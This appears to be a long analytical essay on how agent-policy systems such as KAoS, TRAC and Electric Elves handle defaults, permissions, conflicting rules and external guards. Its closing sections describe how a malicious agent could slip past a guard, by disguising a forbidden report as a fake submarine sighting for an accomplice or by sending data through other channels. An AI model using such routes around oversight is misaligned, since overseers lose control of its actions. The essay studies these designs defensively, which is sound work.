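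Bounds on single changes also don't prevent bad combinations. Suppose Kaa may waive the beep for slow robots, because people can easily step aside, and may raise the speed limit for robots that beep, because people can hear them coming. Kaa waives the beep for a slow robot. Later the robot falls behind schedule, and Kaa raises its speed limit based on a description that lists it as a model that beeps, so the robot is now fast and silent. The two policies concern different actions, so a search for conflicts between policies wouldn't find anything wrong.

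### Where the numbers come from

The beeper calculation assumes that striking a bystander is exactly 20 times as bad as delivering the part is good. Somebody made up that number, and the choice between waiving the rule and keeping it can depend entirely on it. If a strike loses 1,000 points instead of 200, the break-even chance falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and a robot whose camera shows a clear path should no longer move silently. If a strike loses 100 points, the break-even chance is 10 percent.

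Errors in the probability matter as much. If Kaa estimates a 2 percent chance of a strike, it calculates an expected value of 6 points for moving silently. If the real chance is 8 percent, the expected value is −6, which is worse than doing nothing.

Friday's numbers were also guesses, but it handled hundreds of meetings, and its users complained when it got one wrong. Kaa steps in only when something has failed, which should be rare, so its builders have far fewer chances to discover that a number is wrong. The people who supply the numbers may also not be the people harmed, since the robot's owner gains the 10 points while the bystander suffers most of the 200.

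Kaa's design allows other decision methods to replace the influence diagram, but any replacement needs some way to compare a late delivery with an injury. One could ask people directly for the highest chance of injury they would accept. A supervisor who can't say how many points an injury is worth may well be able to say that she would accept a chance of one in a thousand but not one in a hundred. Her answer also gives her a limit she can write into a policy.

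Problems that nobody foresaw are harder for Kaa, because an influence diagram contains only the options and chances that somebody put into it. If the people who wrote a policy never thought of a robot dragging an astronaut's air hose, the people who built the diagram may not have thought of it either, and Kaa will then compare the options it has as if the hose weren't there. Kaa can usefully combine foreseen factors in ways that no one had worked out beforehand, but it can't account for a factor that is missing from the diagram.

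### What people can no longer predict

Bradshaw and Feltovich's group counts interpredictability, the ability to predict each other's actions, among the three requirements for coordination, along with shared knowledge and the ability to redirect one another. People can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what others will do. The group expects policies to make agents more predictable, but a component that changes those policies tends to make them less so.

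In the beeper example, someone who works in the corridor every day learns that robots always beep before they move, so he expects a silent robot to stay where it is. He may step in front of it or put a box down beside it. Once Kaa has waived the obligation to beep, silence no longer means that he is safe, and he has no way of knowing this. He is now more likely to be in the robot's way than someone who had never heard of the rule. If Kaa's estimate of p comes from records of ordinary days, when robots beeped, it will be too low, because the waiver raises the chance of an accident.

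The natural remedy is to require Kaa to notify the people affected. KAoS can express this obligation, as the NASA demonstration did when it required the robot to notify the astronaut of its failure. In the corridor, notifying the supervisor isn't enough, because the man with the box needs the warning. If Kaa can reach everybody nearby, for instance through their handheld devices, the notice serves nearly the same purpose as a beep, and waiving the obligation to beep becomes much safer. If it can't reach them, the calculation should count the lost predictability as a harm, which is a reason to leave the robot where it is.

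The supervisor has a milder version of the same problem. She can ask KAoS whether the current policies permit an action, such as a robot entering the staging area. But to know whether the robot may enter this afternoon, she would also have to predict what Kaa will change by then.

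## What holds by default, and how long a change lasts

When a supervisor asks KAoS whether a robot may do something, the system has to answer even if no policy covers that action, as Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *New Developments in Ontology-Based Policy Management*. A permissive default allows every action that no policy mentions, while a restrictive default forbids them all. The KAoS researchers call a group of agents "laissez-faire" if its default is permissive and "tyrannical" if it is restrictive.

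### An action nobody foresaw

Suppose a school has an agent that buys its supplies. The people who set it up knew of six things it could do, and they wrote two policies: the agent may place orders, and it may not pay invoices. Then the supplier's website starts to offer standing orders, which repeat every month until somebody cancels them. Here is what the agent may do:

| Action | Policy | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
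|---|---|---|---|
| Look up prices | None | Yes | No |
| Check what is in stock | None | Yes | No |
| Email a supplier | None | Yes | No |
| Place an order | Allows it | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel an order | None | Yes | No |
| Pay an invoice | Forbids it | No | No |
| Set up a standing order (new) | None | Yes | No |

With a restrictive default, the school would have to add four permissions, for prices, stock, emails and cancellations, because an agent that may order supplies but may not look up their prices isn't much use. The two defaults would then give the same result for all six known actions and differ only on the seventh. The restrictive default takes some extra work at the start, but it protects the school against actions it hasn't thought of.

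Each default also makes one of the original policies redundant, because the agent could already place orders under the permissive default and already couldn't pay invoices under the restrictive one. People who write policies without knowing the default may therefore think they have changed something when they haven't.

For the seventh action, each default can lead to a different error. The restrictive default blocks a standing order for copier paper that would save the office some work, while the permissive default allows a mistaken standing order that brings the school a new projector every month. Suppose a sensible standing order saves $10 and a mistaken one loses $400 before anybody notices. The permissive default is then better only if fewer than one in 41 standing orders is a mistake.

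People also find out about the two errors in different ways. If the agent reports that it wasn't allowed to set up a standing order, the school can add a permission the same day, so the loss is small. The school learns about the projectors from a bill. This favours the restrictive default, unless the agent doesn't report the restriction and places a separate order for paper every month, so that nobody learns a standing order would have been better.

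To decide about an action, KAoS collects all the policies whose class of actions includes it. If the vocabulary defines a standing order as a kind of order, the permission to place orders also lets the agent set up a standing order, even under the restrictive default. A restrictive default therefore gives little protection if the permissions are very general.

### One default or several

According to the KAoS group's comparison, TRAC and Electric Elves each have a fixed permissive default. This is plainly true of TRAC, since Myers and Morley "assume a permissive environment" because they are interested in work where agents need a lot of autonomy.

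Unforeseen actions are very unlikely in TRAC because its agents can use only the plans in their library. Friday's actions also come from a fixed list. In both systems, the default therefore matters mainly for known actions that nobody has restricted.

In Electric Elves, we also can't infer much from the default about how often the agent acts alone. The default is "permissive" only in the sense that no rule overrides the agent's calculation. If no safety constraint mentions cancelling a meeting, Friday is free to cancel it, but will usually calculate that it is better to ask first.

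KAoS governs agents that other people wrote, so its designers can't list everything those agents might do. KAoS lets users choose a default for each domain, a group of agents or people such as a department or temporary team. A hospital could have a restrictive default for agents that handle patients' records and a permissive one for those that book meeting rooms.

However, as Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues explain in *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, an agent can belong to more than one domain if policy allows it. One policy in the paper, from an experiment on military coalitions, forbids members of a headquarters called Arabello-HQ from sending unencrypted messages to outsiders. Suppose one of these members also belongs to a planning team of agents from several countries and wants to send the team an encrypted map.

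The policy bans unencrypted messages but doesn't permit encrypted ones. No policy applies to the encrypted map, so the default determines whether the agent may send it. If the headquarters has a restrictive default and the team has a permissive one, the agent gets two opposite answers.

KAoS therefore needs a rule for agents that belong to two groups. Uszok and colleagues describe several relations for ranking policies, and the same relations could rank the defaults. Suppose that a general set the headquarters' default in January, and that the team's leader, who has a lower rank, set the team's default in March:

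| What takes precedence | May the agent send the map? |
|---|---|
| The decision of the more senior person | No |
| The more recent decision | Yes |
| A ban over a permission | No |
| The larger group over a group inside it | No answer, as neither group contains the other |

Giving precedence to the more recent decision seems the worst choice here, because the result depends on when each decision happened to be made. If the general's staff set the same default again in April, the agent loses its permission although nobody has changed their mind. Seniority works well inside one army but less well in a coalition, where the general may have no authority over the team's leader. Giving precedence to bans is predictable and reasonably safe, but an agent that joins one restrictive group loses freedom in all its other work too.

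An administrator can also avoid the problem by not letting agents join both groups. *KAoS Policy and Domain Services* says the system may have to check for conflicts when an agent joins a domain, so people can deal with a clash before anyone tries to send a map. But the three kinds of conflict the paper lists are all between explicit policies, and a check for those alone would miss a clash between two defaults.

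Suppose the team's leader now writes a policy allowing members to send each other encrypted maps. Because this policy applies, neither default matters, and the agent may send the map. The general has lost control over this action, even though no policies conflict. A restrictive default works like a lowest-priority ban on everything, so any explicit permission overrides it. To prevent this, the general has to write an actual ban, which could take precedence over the leader's permission.

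### When nobody answers

The default for unmentioned actions is easy to confuse with the default on silence, which is what an agent does if it has asked a person and gets no reply. Suppose the school's agent must get the office manager's approval for anything its policies don't mention. It asks whether it may set up a standing order for paper, at a discount that ends on Friday, but she is on leave. It could do four things:

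- Act. It sets up the standing order.
- Wait. It keeps the request open until she returns. The school loses the discount, and if she approves the request two weeks later without checking the price, the agent may place an order she wouldn't have wanted.
- Treat silence as a refusal. It buys one box of paper in the usual way.
- Ask somebody else, such as the head teacher. He may not answer either, so the agent still needs one of the other three as a last resort.

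An agent that acts when its request goes unanswered is restrictive about unmentioned actions but permissive on silence. This combination can look much safer than it is. Suppose two of the agent's 50 requests each month are for harmful actions, and the manager would refuse both if she saw them. If she answers 60 percent of requests in time, the agent will still carry out an average of 0.8 harmful actions a month. While she is on leave, it will carry out both, as it would under a permissive default, but after a delay.

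The opposite combination is also possible. TRAC permits actions that no rule mentions, but under its permission requirements an agent must get approval before it acts. Taken literally, this rules out acting when nobody replies, though the agent could still wait, try its next plan or ask somebody else. The first version of Friday also had a permissive default and waited for its user to reply. After its builders added a five-minute limit, it acted without a reply once the time ran out.

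Treating silence as a refusal works only for yes-or-no questions. When a TRAC agent consults its supervisor about where to put a staging base, her silence can't count as a refusal because the agent hasn't proposed a location. If the agent can't wait for her answer, it has to choose a location itself or find someone else to choose one.

No option is best for every action. Acting makes sense if delay would do more harm than a mistake, and waiting makes sense if the opportunity will still be there later. Treating silence as a refusal is best when the agent has a tolerable alternative, such as one box of paper. A separate default for each kind of action would therefore be useful. KAoS allows this when a policy prescribes whether Kaa or a person tries first and what happens after a time-out.

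### How long a change lasts

According to the KAoS group's comparison, changes in all three systems last until somebody reverses them. KAoS also offers overrides that last for a single event or a fixed time.

TRAC's rules have no expiry date, but a rule can apply for only part of the time it is in force, so an agent's autonomy can change while the rule stays the same. For example, one rule requires agents to consult the supervisor about staging bases when they are in radio contact. A truck that loses contact in a valley from ten to eleven must consult her before ten, may decide alone for that hour, and must consult her again afterwards.

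KAoS policies can have such conditions too. Jung and colleagues call the conditions that put a policy in or out of force its "effectivity". Uszok and colleagues give the example of a policy that denies access to anyone with two or more failed logon attempts in the last five days. Someone who fails twice on Monday morning, and doesn't try again, gets access back on Saturday. The restriction ends without anyone changing or overriding the policy.

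Handovers are temporary in both TRAC and Electric Elves. If a TRAC supervisor lets a truck abandon one survey at ten o'clock, she has approved only that action. The rule requires permission whenever an action matches it, so the agent has to ask again at eleven about the next survey. In Electric Elves, a handover ends when the user replies or when the agent's plan takes control back. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents often transferred control several times over one decision because a user hadn't responded, which couldn't have happened if the first handover had lasted indefinitely.

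So the published answer is correct if "change" means a rule change, but it makes the adjustments by Electric Elves' agents seem much less temporary than they were, since most lasted only minutes or hours.

The two kinds of KAoS override, for one event or for a set time, also behave differently. Suppose a supervisor lifts the ban on entering a staging area so that a robot can fetch a tool. An override for one event ends when the robot uses it, but a delayed robot might not enter until tomorrow, when people are working there. A one-hour override ends on time, but the robot could enter 20 times before then. If the supervisor wants a single trip this afternoon, she needs both limits. She should also decide what happens if the hour runs out while the robot is inside, because a ban on entering doesn't require it to leave.

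Letting a permission expire is safer than letting a ban expire. If someone forgets to renew a permission, the agent stops and has to ask. But suppose a supervisor closes a flooded road to trucks for 24 hours and the flood lasts for 30. If she forgets to renew the ban, trucks will drive into the water. A temporary ban should probably end only when a person or a reliable sensor confirms that the reason for it has gone.

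### Lasting approvals in current AI agents

AI agents that use people's personal data raise the same questions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note that agents such as ChatGPT took their permission systems from older software. Some of that software requests every permission at installation, so its developers must know in advance what it will need. An AI agent decides what it needs while it works, so it often takes actions that nobody foresaw. Other software requests each permission when it is needed. That is tolerable for a phone app that needs the user's location, but an agent may need many pieces of data for one task, and its user will soon tire of answering.

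Lasting approvals reduce the number of questions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people could choose between four answers when an agent wanted to share their data with a tool:

1. Always share it.
2. Share it once, and ask again in future.
3. Refuse once, and ask again in future.
4. Never share it.

An answer of "always" or "never" settles the present handover and changes the rules for all later cases. TRAC's supervisor has to answer the request and then edit her rules in a separate step. The single click is more convenient, but the user makes the rule while thinking about only one case.

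According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular purposes, offer the first three answers but not the fourth. A user can therefore stop the questions permanently only by agreeing. Someone who never wants to share an address has to refuse each time, and carelessly choosing "always" once would allow sharing from then on.

The researchers recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two people's responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant. They first picked the tools and data it would need for five requests, then answered 20 questions about permissions. Five of the 20 questions included a request for data the assistant didn't need. Participants saw a warning that this might happen.

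About 83 percent of participants chose "always share" at least once, and 68 percent chose "never share" at least once. On average, they chose "always" for 33.8 percent of the data and "never" for 10.7 percent. The answers also depended on whether participants thought that the assistant needed the data:

| Data | Always share | Share once | Refuse once | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, and participant thought so | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
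| Needed, but participant thought not | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Not needed, but participant thought so | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Not needed, and participant thought not | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row. Participants shared more than a third of the data they had correctly judged unnecessary, and they gave a lasting approval for about a sixth of it. Sharing something once by mistake gives it to one tool once, but after a lasting approval the mistake can recur with every similar request, without the user being asked again and having a chance to notice.

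The requests were imaginary, so the percentages may not apply to real use. The researchers asked about privacy at the start to make participants more careful, which probably reduced sharing. But people who are told to train an assistant may give more lasting answers than people who just want to book a flight. A more informative study would count how many lasting approvals real users have given and how many they would still give if asked again.

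The study also suggests that lasting approvals should be narrow. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6 percent of entertainment data but 22.2 percent of financial data. Within travel, the figure was 43.9 percent for a calendar and 17.8 percent for a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans. A single lasting approval for "travel" would be too broad for many people, but a separate one for every tool and type of data would bring back most of the questions that lasting approvals are meant to avoid.

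Wu and colleagues propose that a program should predict the user's answer in each case, rather than apply one default to everything. The prediction draws on that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. Their model matched participants' actual choices 85.1 percent of the time, or 66.9 percent when it had no earlier choices from the person. But only 3 percent of participants never shared anything unnecessary, so even a model that predicted every choice correctly would share too much.

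The model's accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it decided only the cases in which it was confident. The rest would presumably go to the user. Electric Elves' builders rejected this rule of asking the user only when the program is uncertain. The rule has the same weakness here, since a program that was confident enough would send even a passport number without asking.

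## Who has the last word when person and agent disagree

The final arbiter for a class of actions is the party whose decision stands when person and agent disagree about one of those actions. In the KAoS group's example, a person may always take over a drone that is about to crash, whatever the drone's own program was going to do. The pilot therefore has the last word on where the drone flies, except that nobody, including the pilot, may crash it on purpose.

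The last word may belong to someone other than the party that starts a change of control or the component that enforces a limit. Suppose the drone's program detects a hill ahead and starts a handover by sounding an alarm. The pilot then decides whether to climb or turn. If he steers at the hill instead, a KAoS guard outside the drone's program can block the command. The guard only applies a policy, so whoever wrote that policy has the last word on deliberate crashes.

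### Whether the question arises in TRAC

The KAoS researchers write that the question of who has the final say "does not arise" in TRAC, because TRAC can't express authorizations. They seem to reason that people and agents can dispute the last word only where a rule allows or forbids something. They classify all of TRAC's rules as obligations, so there would be no permission or prohibition to overrule.

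TRAC indeed has no separate kind of rule for authorizations, but its supervisor still prevails over an agent whenever she refuses it permission.

She can also forbid things in advance. Myers and Morley write that strategy preferences may restrict which plans an agent should use, and one of their examples amounts to "Don't execute plan P". In their original model, the agent discards every plan that violates a preference applying to its situation, then chooses among the rest. A preference that lists Abandon as a prohibited feature therefore has the same effect as a KAoS ban on abandoning tasks, provided the agent follows its rules.

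The KAoS group is right that TRAC can't express every rule about who has the last word. A strategy preference describes an agent's situation and the plans it should use there. It can't restrict the supervisor's own actions, so no preference could stop her from sending a truck over a bridge that is about to collapse. A preference also doesn't record who wrote it. If a medical chief and a road engineer both directed the trucks, TRAC would have no direct way to give the chief the last word on emergencies and the engineer the last word on repairs.

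TRAC always gives the supervisor the last word. However, she can still lose control of a decision if her own rules contradict each other.

### When rules conflict

A supervisor might tell the trucks to respond to medical emergencies at once, and also not to interrupt surveys. Myers and Morley call this a direct conflict, because the two preferences make incompatible recommendations for the same choice. Preferences that name different locations for one staging base also conflict directly. In an indirect conflict, the recommended plans are compatible at first but interfere later, for instance because both need the same vehicle. This is hard to detect in advance, and Myers and Morley leave it aside.

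A direct conflict defeats the filter. Every plan violates one preference or the other, so the agent discards them all and has nothing left to do. Myers and Morley therefore replaced the filter with a score for each plan:

score = (sum of the priorities of the preferences it satisfies) − (sum of the priorities of those it violates)

Suppose a truck is surveying bridges when an emergency occurs in a town that it can reach only by the coast road. Three of the supervisor's preferences apply, with made-up priorities:

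| Preference | Priority | Go to the town | Continue the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to medical emergencies at once | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Don't interrupt surveys | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| Keep off the coast road | 3 | −3 | +3 |
| Score | | −1 | +1 |

The truck continues its survey, although the supervisor gave the emergency rule the highest priority. In KAoS the highest-priority policy would prevail, so the truck would go to the emergency. TRAC's method makes sense if the two smaller harms add up to more than the larger one. The KAoS method is easier to predict, because adding another low-priority policy can't change the result.

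The score also weakens bans. Under the filter, a preference against using the coast road was absolute, but under the score other preferences can outweigh it. To make it absolute again, the supervisor would have to give it a higher priority than all the others combined, and raise that priority whenever she added other preferences. She could instead require permission for the coast road and always refuse, but then she would have to answer every request.

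Myers and Morley expect a complete system to let people help resolve conflicts, but their techniques handle conflicting preferences automatically. When the supervisor's instructions conflict, the agent drops one without telling her. She has the last word only in that she supplied the priorities, probably without this emergency in mind.

A preference can also clash with the situation, which Myers and Morley call a situated conflict. The plan for responding at once requires a free vehicle. If the truck is busy with a survey, the agent wouldn't normally consider that plan, however strongly the supervisor recommended it. TRAC gets around this by finding steps that would make the missing condition true, in this case pausing or ending the survey, and putting them before the response in a new plan. The new plan keeps the features of both the added steps and the original plan, so a preference against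 delaying surveys still counts against it.

This doesn't work for obstacles that a truck can't change, such as the weather. Interrupting a task may also require extra steps. For example, a truck that has already loaded supplies for one town might have to leave them at a depot for another vehicle to deliver.

Somebody then has to decide whether the interruption is worthwhile. Myers and Morley consider a formula that would settle every case, but it would have to weigh unlike things, such as the importance of one task and the work of abandoning another. Having the supervisor decide each case is more flexible but might take up much of her time. Their compromise is to write rules for the clear cases and let her decide the rest. For example, a rule might let an agent interrupt a task only if the new one has a higher priority and the cost of recovery is below 0.5.

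KAoS checks for conflicts when somebody writes or changes a policy, so an administrator can think about them before any robot is waiting for an answer. But this check can't find a conflict that exists only because a particular truck is busy at a particular moment. TRAC can find that conflict when it occurs, though by then the supervisor may have no time to deal with it.

### Safety constraints in Electric Elves

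Disagreements in Electric Elves are often about what the user's agent, Friday, has calculated it should do. For example, Friday may calculate that it should postpone a meeting when its user would rather decide for himself. After using the system for a while, some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would be left to them.

Scerri and colleagues point out that a user may know things about himself that the programmers don't, for example that he always answers when he is in his office at the start of a meeting. He probably can't express this as rewards and transition probabilities. A constraint lets him tell Friday directly, whereas Friday might need many meetings to learn it from experience.

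Pynadath and Tambe, in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), introduced four types of constraint. The user describes a situation by choosing values for some of the features in Friday's model, such as the meeting time or his own location. The constraint then limits which plans Friday may follow:

| Constraint | What the plan must guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The chance of ever reaching the state is 0 | The meeting is at noon |
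| Forbidden action | The chance of reaching the state and then taking the action is 0 | Doing anything except asking the user, when he is in his office at the start of the meeting |
| Required state | The chance of eventually reaching the state is 1 | The others know whether he is coming |
| Required action | The chance of eventually reaching the state and taking the action is 1 | Asking him before the meeting starts |

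The examples of forbidding an action come from Scerri and colleagues, but the examples of requiring one are invented. Some users did forbid their Friday agents to move meetings to lunchtime.

A constraint is much stricter than a large penalty. Suppose an action gains 5 points but has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a noon meeting. If noon meetings carry a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected loss is only 1 point, so Friday would take the action. Friday cannot take it under a constraint against noon meetings, because the chance of one has to be exactly zero.

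The effects of a constraint also spread backwards through the plan. If constraints forbid every action in some state, Friday must never enter that state. Any earlier action that might lead there is forbidden too, and so on.

This can produce results that no user intended. Suppose a user forbids Friday to do anything except ask him during the last five minutes before a meeting, and also forbids it to ask him while he is on the phone. (Friday's real model didn't include phone calls.) If he is on the phone five minutes before the meeting, Friday has no permitted action, so it has to avoid that situation. It can't stop him from making a call, but it could cancel the meeting an hour beforehand, even though he wrote the constraints to keep it from bothering him or acting on its own.

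If the user also forbids cancellation, there may be no acceptable plan left. Pynadath and Tambe modified the standard method for solving Markov decision processes to obey the constraints and proved the new method correct, but no algorithm can satisfy constraints that contradict each other. The proof also can't guarantee that Friday's model is right. A constraint that applies when the user is in his office has no effect if Friday wrongly infers that he has gone home.

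When no plan satisfies all the constraints, one of them has to be relaxed, and it seems reasonable for the user to choose which. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a similar problem, in which an agent can't find a useful plan whose side effects it knows to be safe. The agent may not relax a constraint without the user's permission, so it tries to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one.

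In the meeting example, Friday could ask its user early in the day whether it may interrupt a phone call. If he agrees, the other constraints can stay. Friday still needs a default in case he does not reply.

Even a user who replies to the agent may not have the last word. Suppose he has forbidden noon meetings, but when Friday asks him about a delayed meeting, he tells it to move the meeting to noon. Taken literally, the earlier constraint still forbids the move, so it overrides his new instruction unless he remembers to change the constraint first.

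### Limits on people

The safety constraints in Electric Elves limit only the agent, while KAoS policies can also limit people. For example, one KAoS policy bans people from deliberately crashing the drone.

Organisations routinely limit what their members may do. The drone's owner has an interest in keeping it intact, and people on the ground have a stronger interest in not being hit. The pilot may be angry, exhausted, or a stranger who has stolen a password, and rules that bind only the agents don't protect anyone from what the pilot does.

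The main difficulty is that a computer can observe a drone's steep descent but not the pilot's purpose. Suppose pilots make 1,000 steep descents, and two are attempts to crash. A program that recognises both but misclassifies 1 percent of the other 998 will block about 12 descents, ten of them wrongly. A wrong block may be tolerable if the pilot can descend more gently, but it could be disastrous if a fire on board makes landing urgent.

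The ban may also be wrong in a case that the program classifies correctly. If the engine is failing near a village, a responsible pilot might crash the drone in an empty field. The policy's author could add an exception for this but, unlike the pilot, can't see the village. The pilot may also get the blame for an accident that the policy prevented him from avoiding.

A disagreement over such a limit is really between its author and the pilot. The author set it in advance, with time to think but without knowing the circumstances, while the pilot has better information but must decide under pressure. One compromise is to let the pilot override the ban if a second person agrees. This makes a deliberate crash by one angry pilot unlikely but still allows a crash in the field if the second person answers in time.

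The idea that an agent should sometimes disobey a person is much older than KAoS. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's principle that an agent must protect people from harm even if that means disobeying them. They asked how to define harm and when an agent should stop a person from harming herself.

Whoever writes a policy can list particular actions instead of defining harm in general. But the list doesn't settle when to overrule a person who endangers only herself. If an astronaut with little oxygen wants to go outside to make a repair, a robot that refuses to open the airlock might save her life or prevent her from saving the station.

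Pynadath and Tambe presented their work as a response to Weld and Etzioni, but their safety constraints differ somewhat from Asimov's scheme, in which preventing harm comes before obeying orders. A safety constraint is itself an order from the user that overrides the agent's own calculation, so it protects people only from the harms that somebody thought to rule out.

Who has the last word could depend on who is giving the order as well as on the action. According to *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*, Robin Murphy, an expert on rescue robots, and her colleague David Woods proposed replacements for Asimov's laws, one of which requires robots to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. For example, a bystander might be allowed to stop a robot that is moving towards him but not to send it anywhere. Letting many people stop a robot is usually safer than letting them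 start it, although stopping isn't safe for a drone in the air.

### Doing more or less than the person asked

An agent can also disagree with a person about what help he needs. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, distinguish several levels of help that an agent might give. Suppose a user asks his assistant to book the nine o'clock train to a meeting in another city:

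| Level | What it means | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | It does exactly what he asked | Books the nine o'clock train |
| Over-help | It does what he asked and more | Also books a taxi from the station |
| Critical help | It gets the result he wanted in a different way | Books the half past eight train, because the later one often arrives too late |
| Critical over-help | It changes the method and also does more | Books the earlier train and a taxi |
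| Hyper-critical help | It serves an interest he hadn't considered, without fully doing what he asked | Arranges a video call, because a storm is coming |

Falcone and Castelfranchi think a good helper sometimes has to go beyond the request, since the person making it may know less about the situation than the helper does. The task might be impossible, or might endanger another of the person's goals. But the more an agent decides for itself, the more likely it is to do something the person didn't expect.

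They describe two kinds of reason a user might object to such help, which may interfere with his goals. He might have planned to meet a colleague on the nine o'clock train, or he might know that the earlier train is even less reliable. The assistant could avoid both problems by telling him what it plans to do and asking whether he knows of a reason not to.

The other kind of objection concerns the helper's role. If the assistant isn't entitled to spend money on taxis, the user can object even if the taxi turns out to be useful. Falcone and Castelfranchi say a helper is entitled to take some initiative if both parties know that the user is committed not to oppose it or be surprised by it.

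Whether an agent's extra help was useful is therefore a separate question from whether the agent was entitled to give it. The user is usually the better judge of what he wants, though the assistant may know more about the trains. Entitlement is easier to put into a policy than usefulness. KAoS could forbid the assistant to book taxis, or let it book them up to a certain price, without anyone deciding whether a particular taxi was a good idea.

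Falcone and Castelfranchi say less about under-help, in which the agent does only part of the task, but they note that an agent may need to take on less than the user expected because it lacks the competence, the knowledge or the right conditions. For example, the assistant might find three suitable trains and leave the choice to the user. This is sensible if the fares differ a lot, but if they are the same and he is busy, he would probably have preferred a ticket.

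A user can't object to under-help, where the assistant does less than he asked, until he finds out about it. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities for checking a delegated task: the user checks it, the assistant checks it, a third agent checks it, or nobody does. If an assistant asked to buy a train ticket checks its own work, it may count the task as finished once it has found a train, and the user may not learn that he has no ticket until he gets to the station.

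## Who enforces the limits: the agent itself or something outside it

In TRAC and Electric Elves, the agent itself enforces the limits on what it may do. In KAoS, a separate component called a guard checks an action against policy before the agent can carry it out. This difference matters most when the agent doesn't work as its builders intended.

### One forbidden message in three designs

In the military coalition experiment that Bradshaw and colleagues describe, a fictional country called Arabello has just joined the coalition. One of its agents, Arabello-Intel, can report what Arabello's network of underwater sensors detects, and the coalition wants these reports because it is looking for an enemy submarine. Arabello's administrators agree to share reports on one class of enemy submarine, but not on other vessels such as Arabello's own.

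Suppose the sensors have detected an enemy submarine and an Arabello frigate in a bay, and a coalition agent asks for everything detected there. Arabello-Intel has a plan for answering such requests in full.

If Arabello-Intel were a TRAC agent, its supervisor could require it to get permission before reporting on an Arabello ship. A metalevel plan, which controls the agent's other plans, would check the full answer against this requirement before the agent sent it. If the supervisor refused permission, the agent might report only the submarine.

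In Electric Elves, the limit takes effect earlier, while the agent is still planning. A user could forbid any state in which the coalition has the frigate's position. The agent would then never choose to give the full answer. It would also avoid an indirect route, such as giving the list to an ally who might forward it, provided its model included that route. Weld and Etzioni had already proposed limits inside the planner in 1994, as "dont-disturb" constraints on what a plan may change.

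In KAoS, the same message goes through these steps:

1. Arabello-Intel decides to send the full answer and calls the platform's function for sending messages.
2. An enforcer, a piece of software attached to that function, intercepts the call.
3. The enforcer checks with the guard whether policy authorizes this message from this sender to this recipient.
4. The message mentions a frigate, so the answer is no.
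5. The enforcer blocks the message.

Arabello-Intel's reasons for sending the message make no difference here, and its programmers may never have heard of the policy.

The guard can answer quickly because KAoS has done the difficult work beforehand. Arabello's administrators wrote two policies. One bans all communication with outsiders. The other has a higher priority and allows Arabello-Intel to send coalition members any message that passes a filter on its content. The two policies conflict, so KAoS keeps the permission and replaces the ban with three narrower ones:

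- Arabello's other agents may not send messages to anyone outside Arabello.
- Arabello-Intel may not send messages to outsiders who don't belong to the coalition.
- Arabello-Intel may not send coalition members a message that fails the filter.

Once an administrator has approved this result, KAoS distributes the new policies to the places where they apply.

### The argument for a guard

The KAoS group's case for enforcement outside the agent has two premises:

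1. Agents may be faulty or malicious.
2. A faulty or malicious agent may fail to apply its own rules.

Bradshaw and colleagues want policies to work without the agent's consent or even its awareness, and to prevent harm wherever possible instead of punishing the agent afterwards. If policies are to meet both aims, a limit that has to hold whatever the agent does needs a trusted component outside the agent.

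The teams that built TRAC and Electric Elves had less reason to accept the first premise. Myers and Morley write that if one of their agents refuses a task, it does so because it has different information, not because its interests conflict with anyone else's. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the safety constraints in Electric Elves also assume similar agents that are motivated to cooperate. These assumptions were reasonable for teams that wrote all their own agents, but KAoS governs agents written by other people.

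Here is how the two kinds of enforcement would deal with the frigate report if Arabello-Intel were one of four different agents:

| Agent | Rule inside the agent | Guard outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Stops the report | Would also stop it, but has nothing to do |
| Faulty | Stops it only if the fault is somewhere else | Stops it |
| Malicious | Doesn't stop it | Stops an open report, but perhaps not a disguised one |
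| Sound but badly informed | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the guard has better information |

For the sound agent, the first premise is false and the guard only adds a short delay. But Arabello's administrators may not be able to tell that the agent is sound. Reading all the code of an agent that somebody else wrote takes a long time, and the next version may be different. With a guard, they can rely on the limit without knowing whether the agent is sound.

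The second premise is worded with "may" because only some faults in an agent disable its own check. If the fault is in the part that estimates a submarine's speed, the check still works. If a programmer forgot to label a plan as one that reports on ships, the metalevel plan finds no match and the agent sends the report. The guard doesn't use the agent's plan labels, so this fault doesn't affect it.

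The case for a guard is strongest when the agent is malicious, because such an agent can leave out the check. But even a guard may not be enough. The agent could report a nonexistent enemy submarine at the frigate's position. The message would pass a filter that checks for the permitted class of vessel, and an accomplice in the coalition would know it referred to the frigate.

The two premises don't cover a badly informed agent. Suppose the sensors mistake the frigate for an enemy submarine. The agent follows its rule correctly and sends the report, and a guard that goes by the message's content lets it through. The guard could catch the mistake if it had a separate list of where Arabello's ships are. Without one, moving enforcement outside the agent makes no difference, because the agent and the guard both rely on the same mistaken identification.

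So the argument works for malicious agents and many faulty ones, as long as the guard is more reliable than the agent. It plausibly is, because a program that compares requests with a few policies is much simpler than one that plans, and so easier to test.

### Covering every route to an action

A guard that checks messages is useless if the agent can send them some other way. Arabello-Intel might open its own network connection, write the frigate's position into a file that others can read, or get another agent to pass it on.

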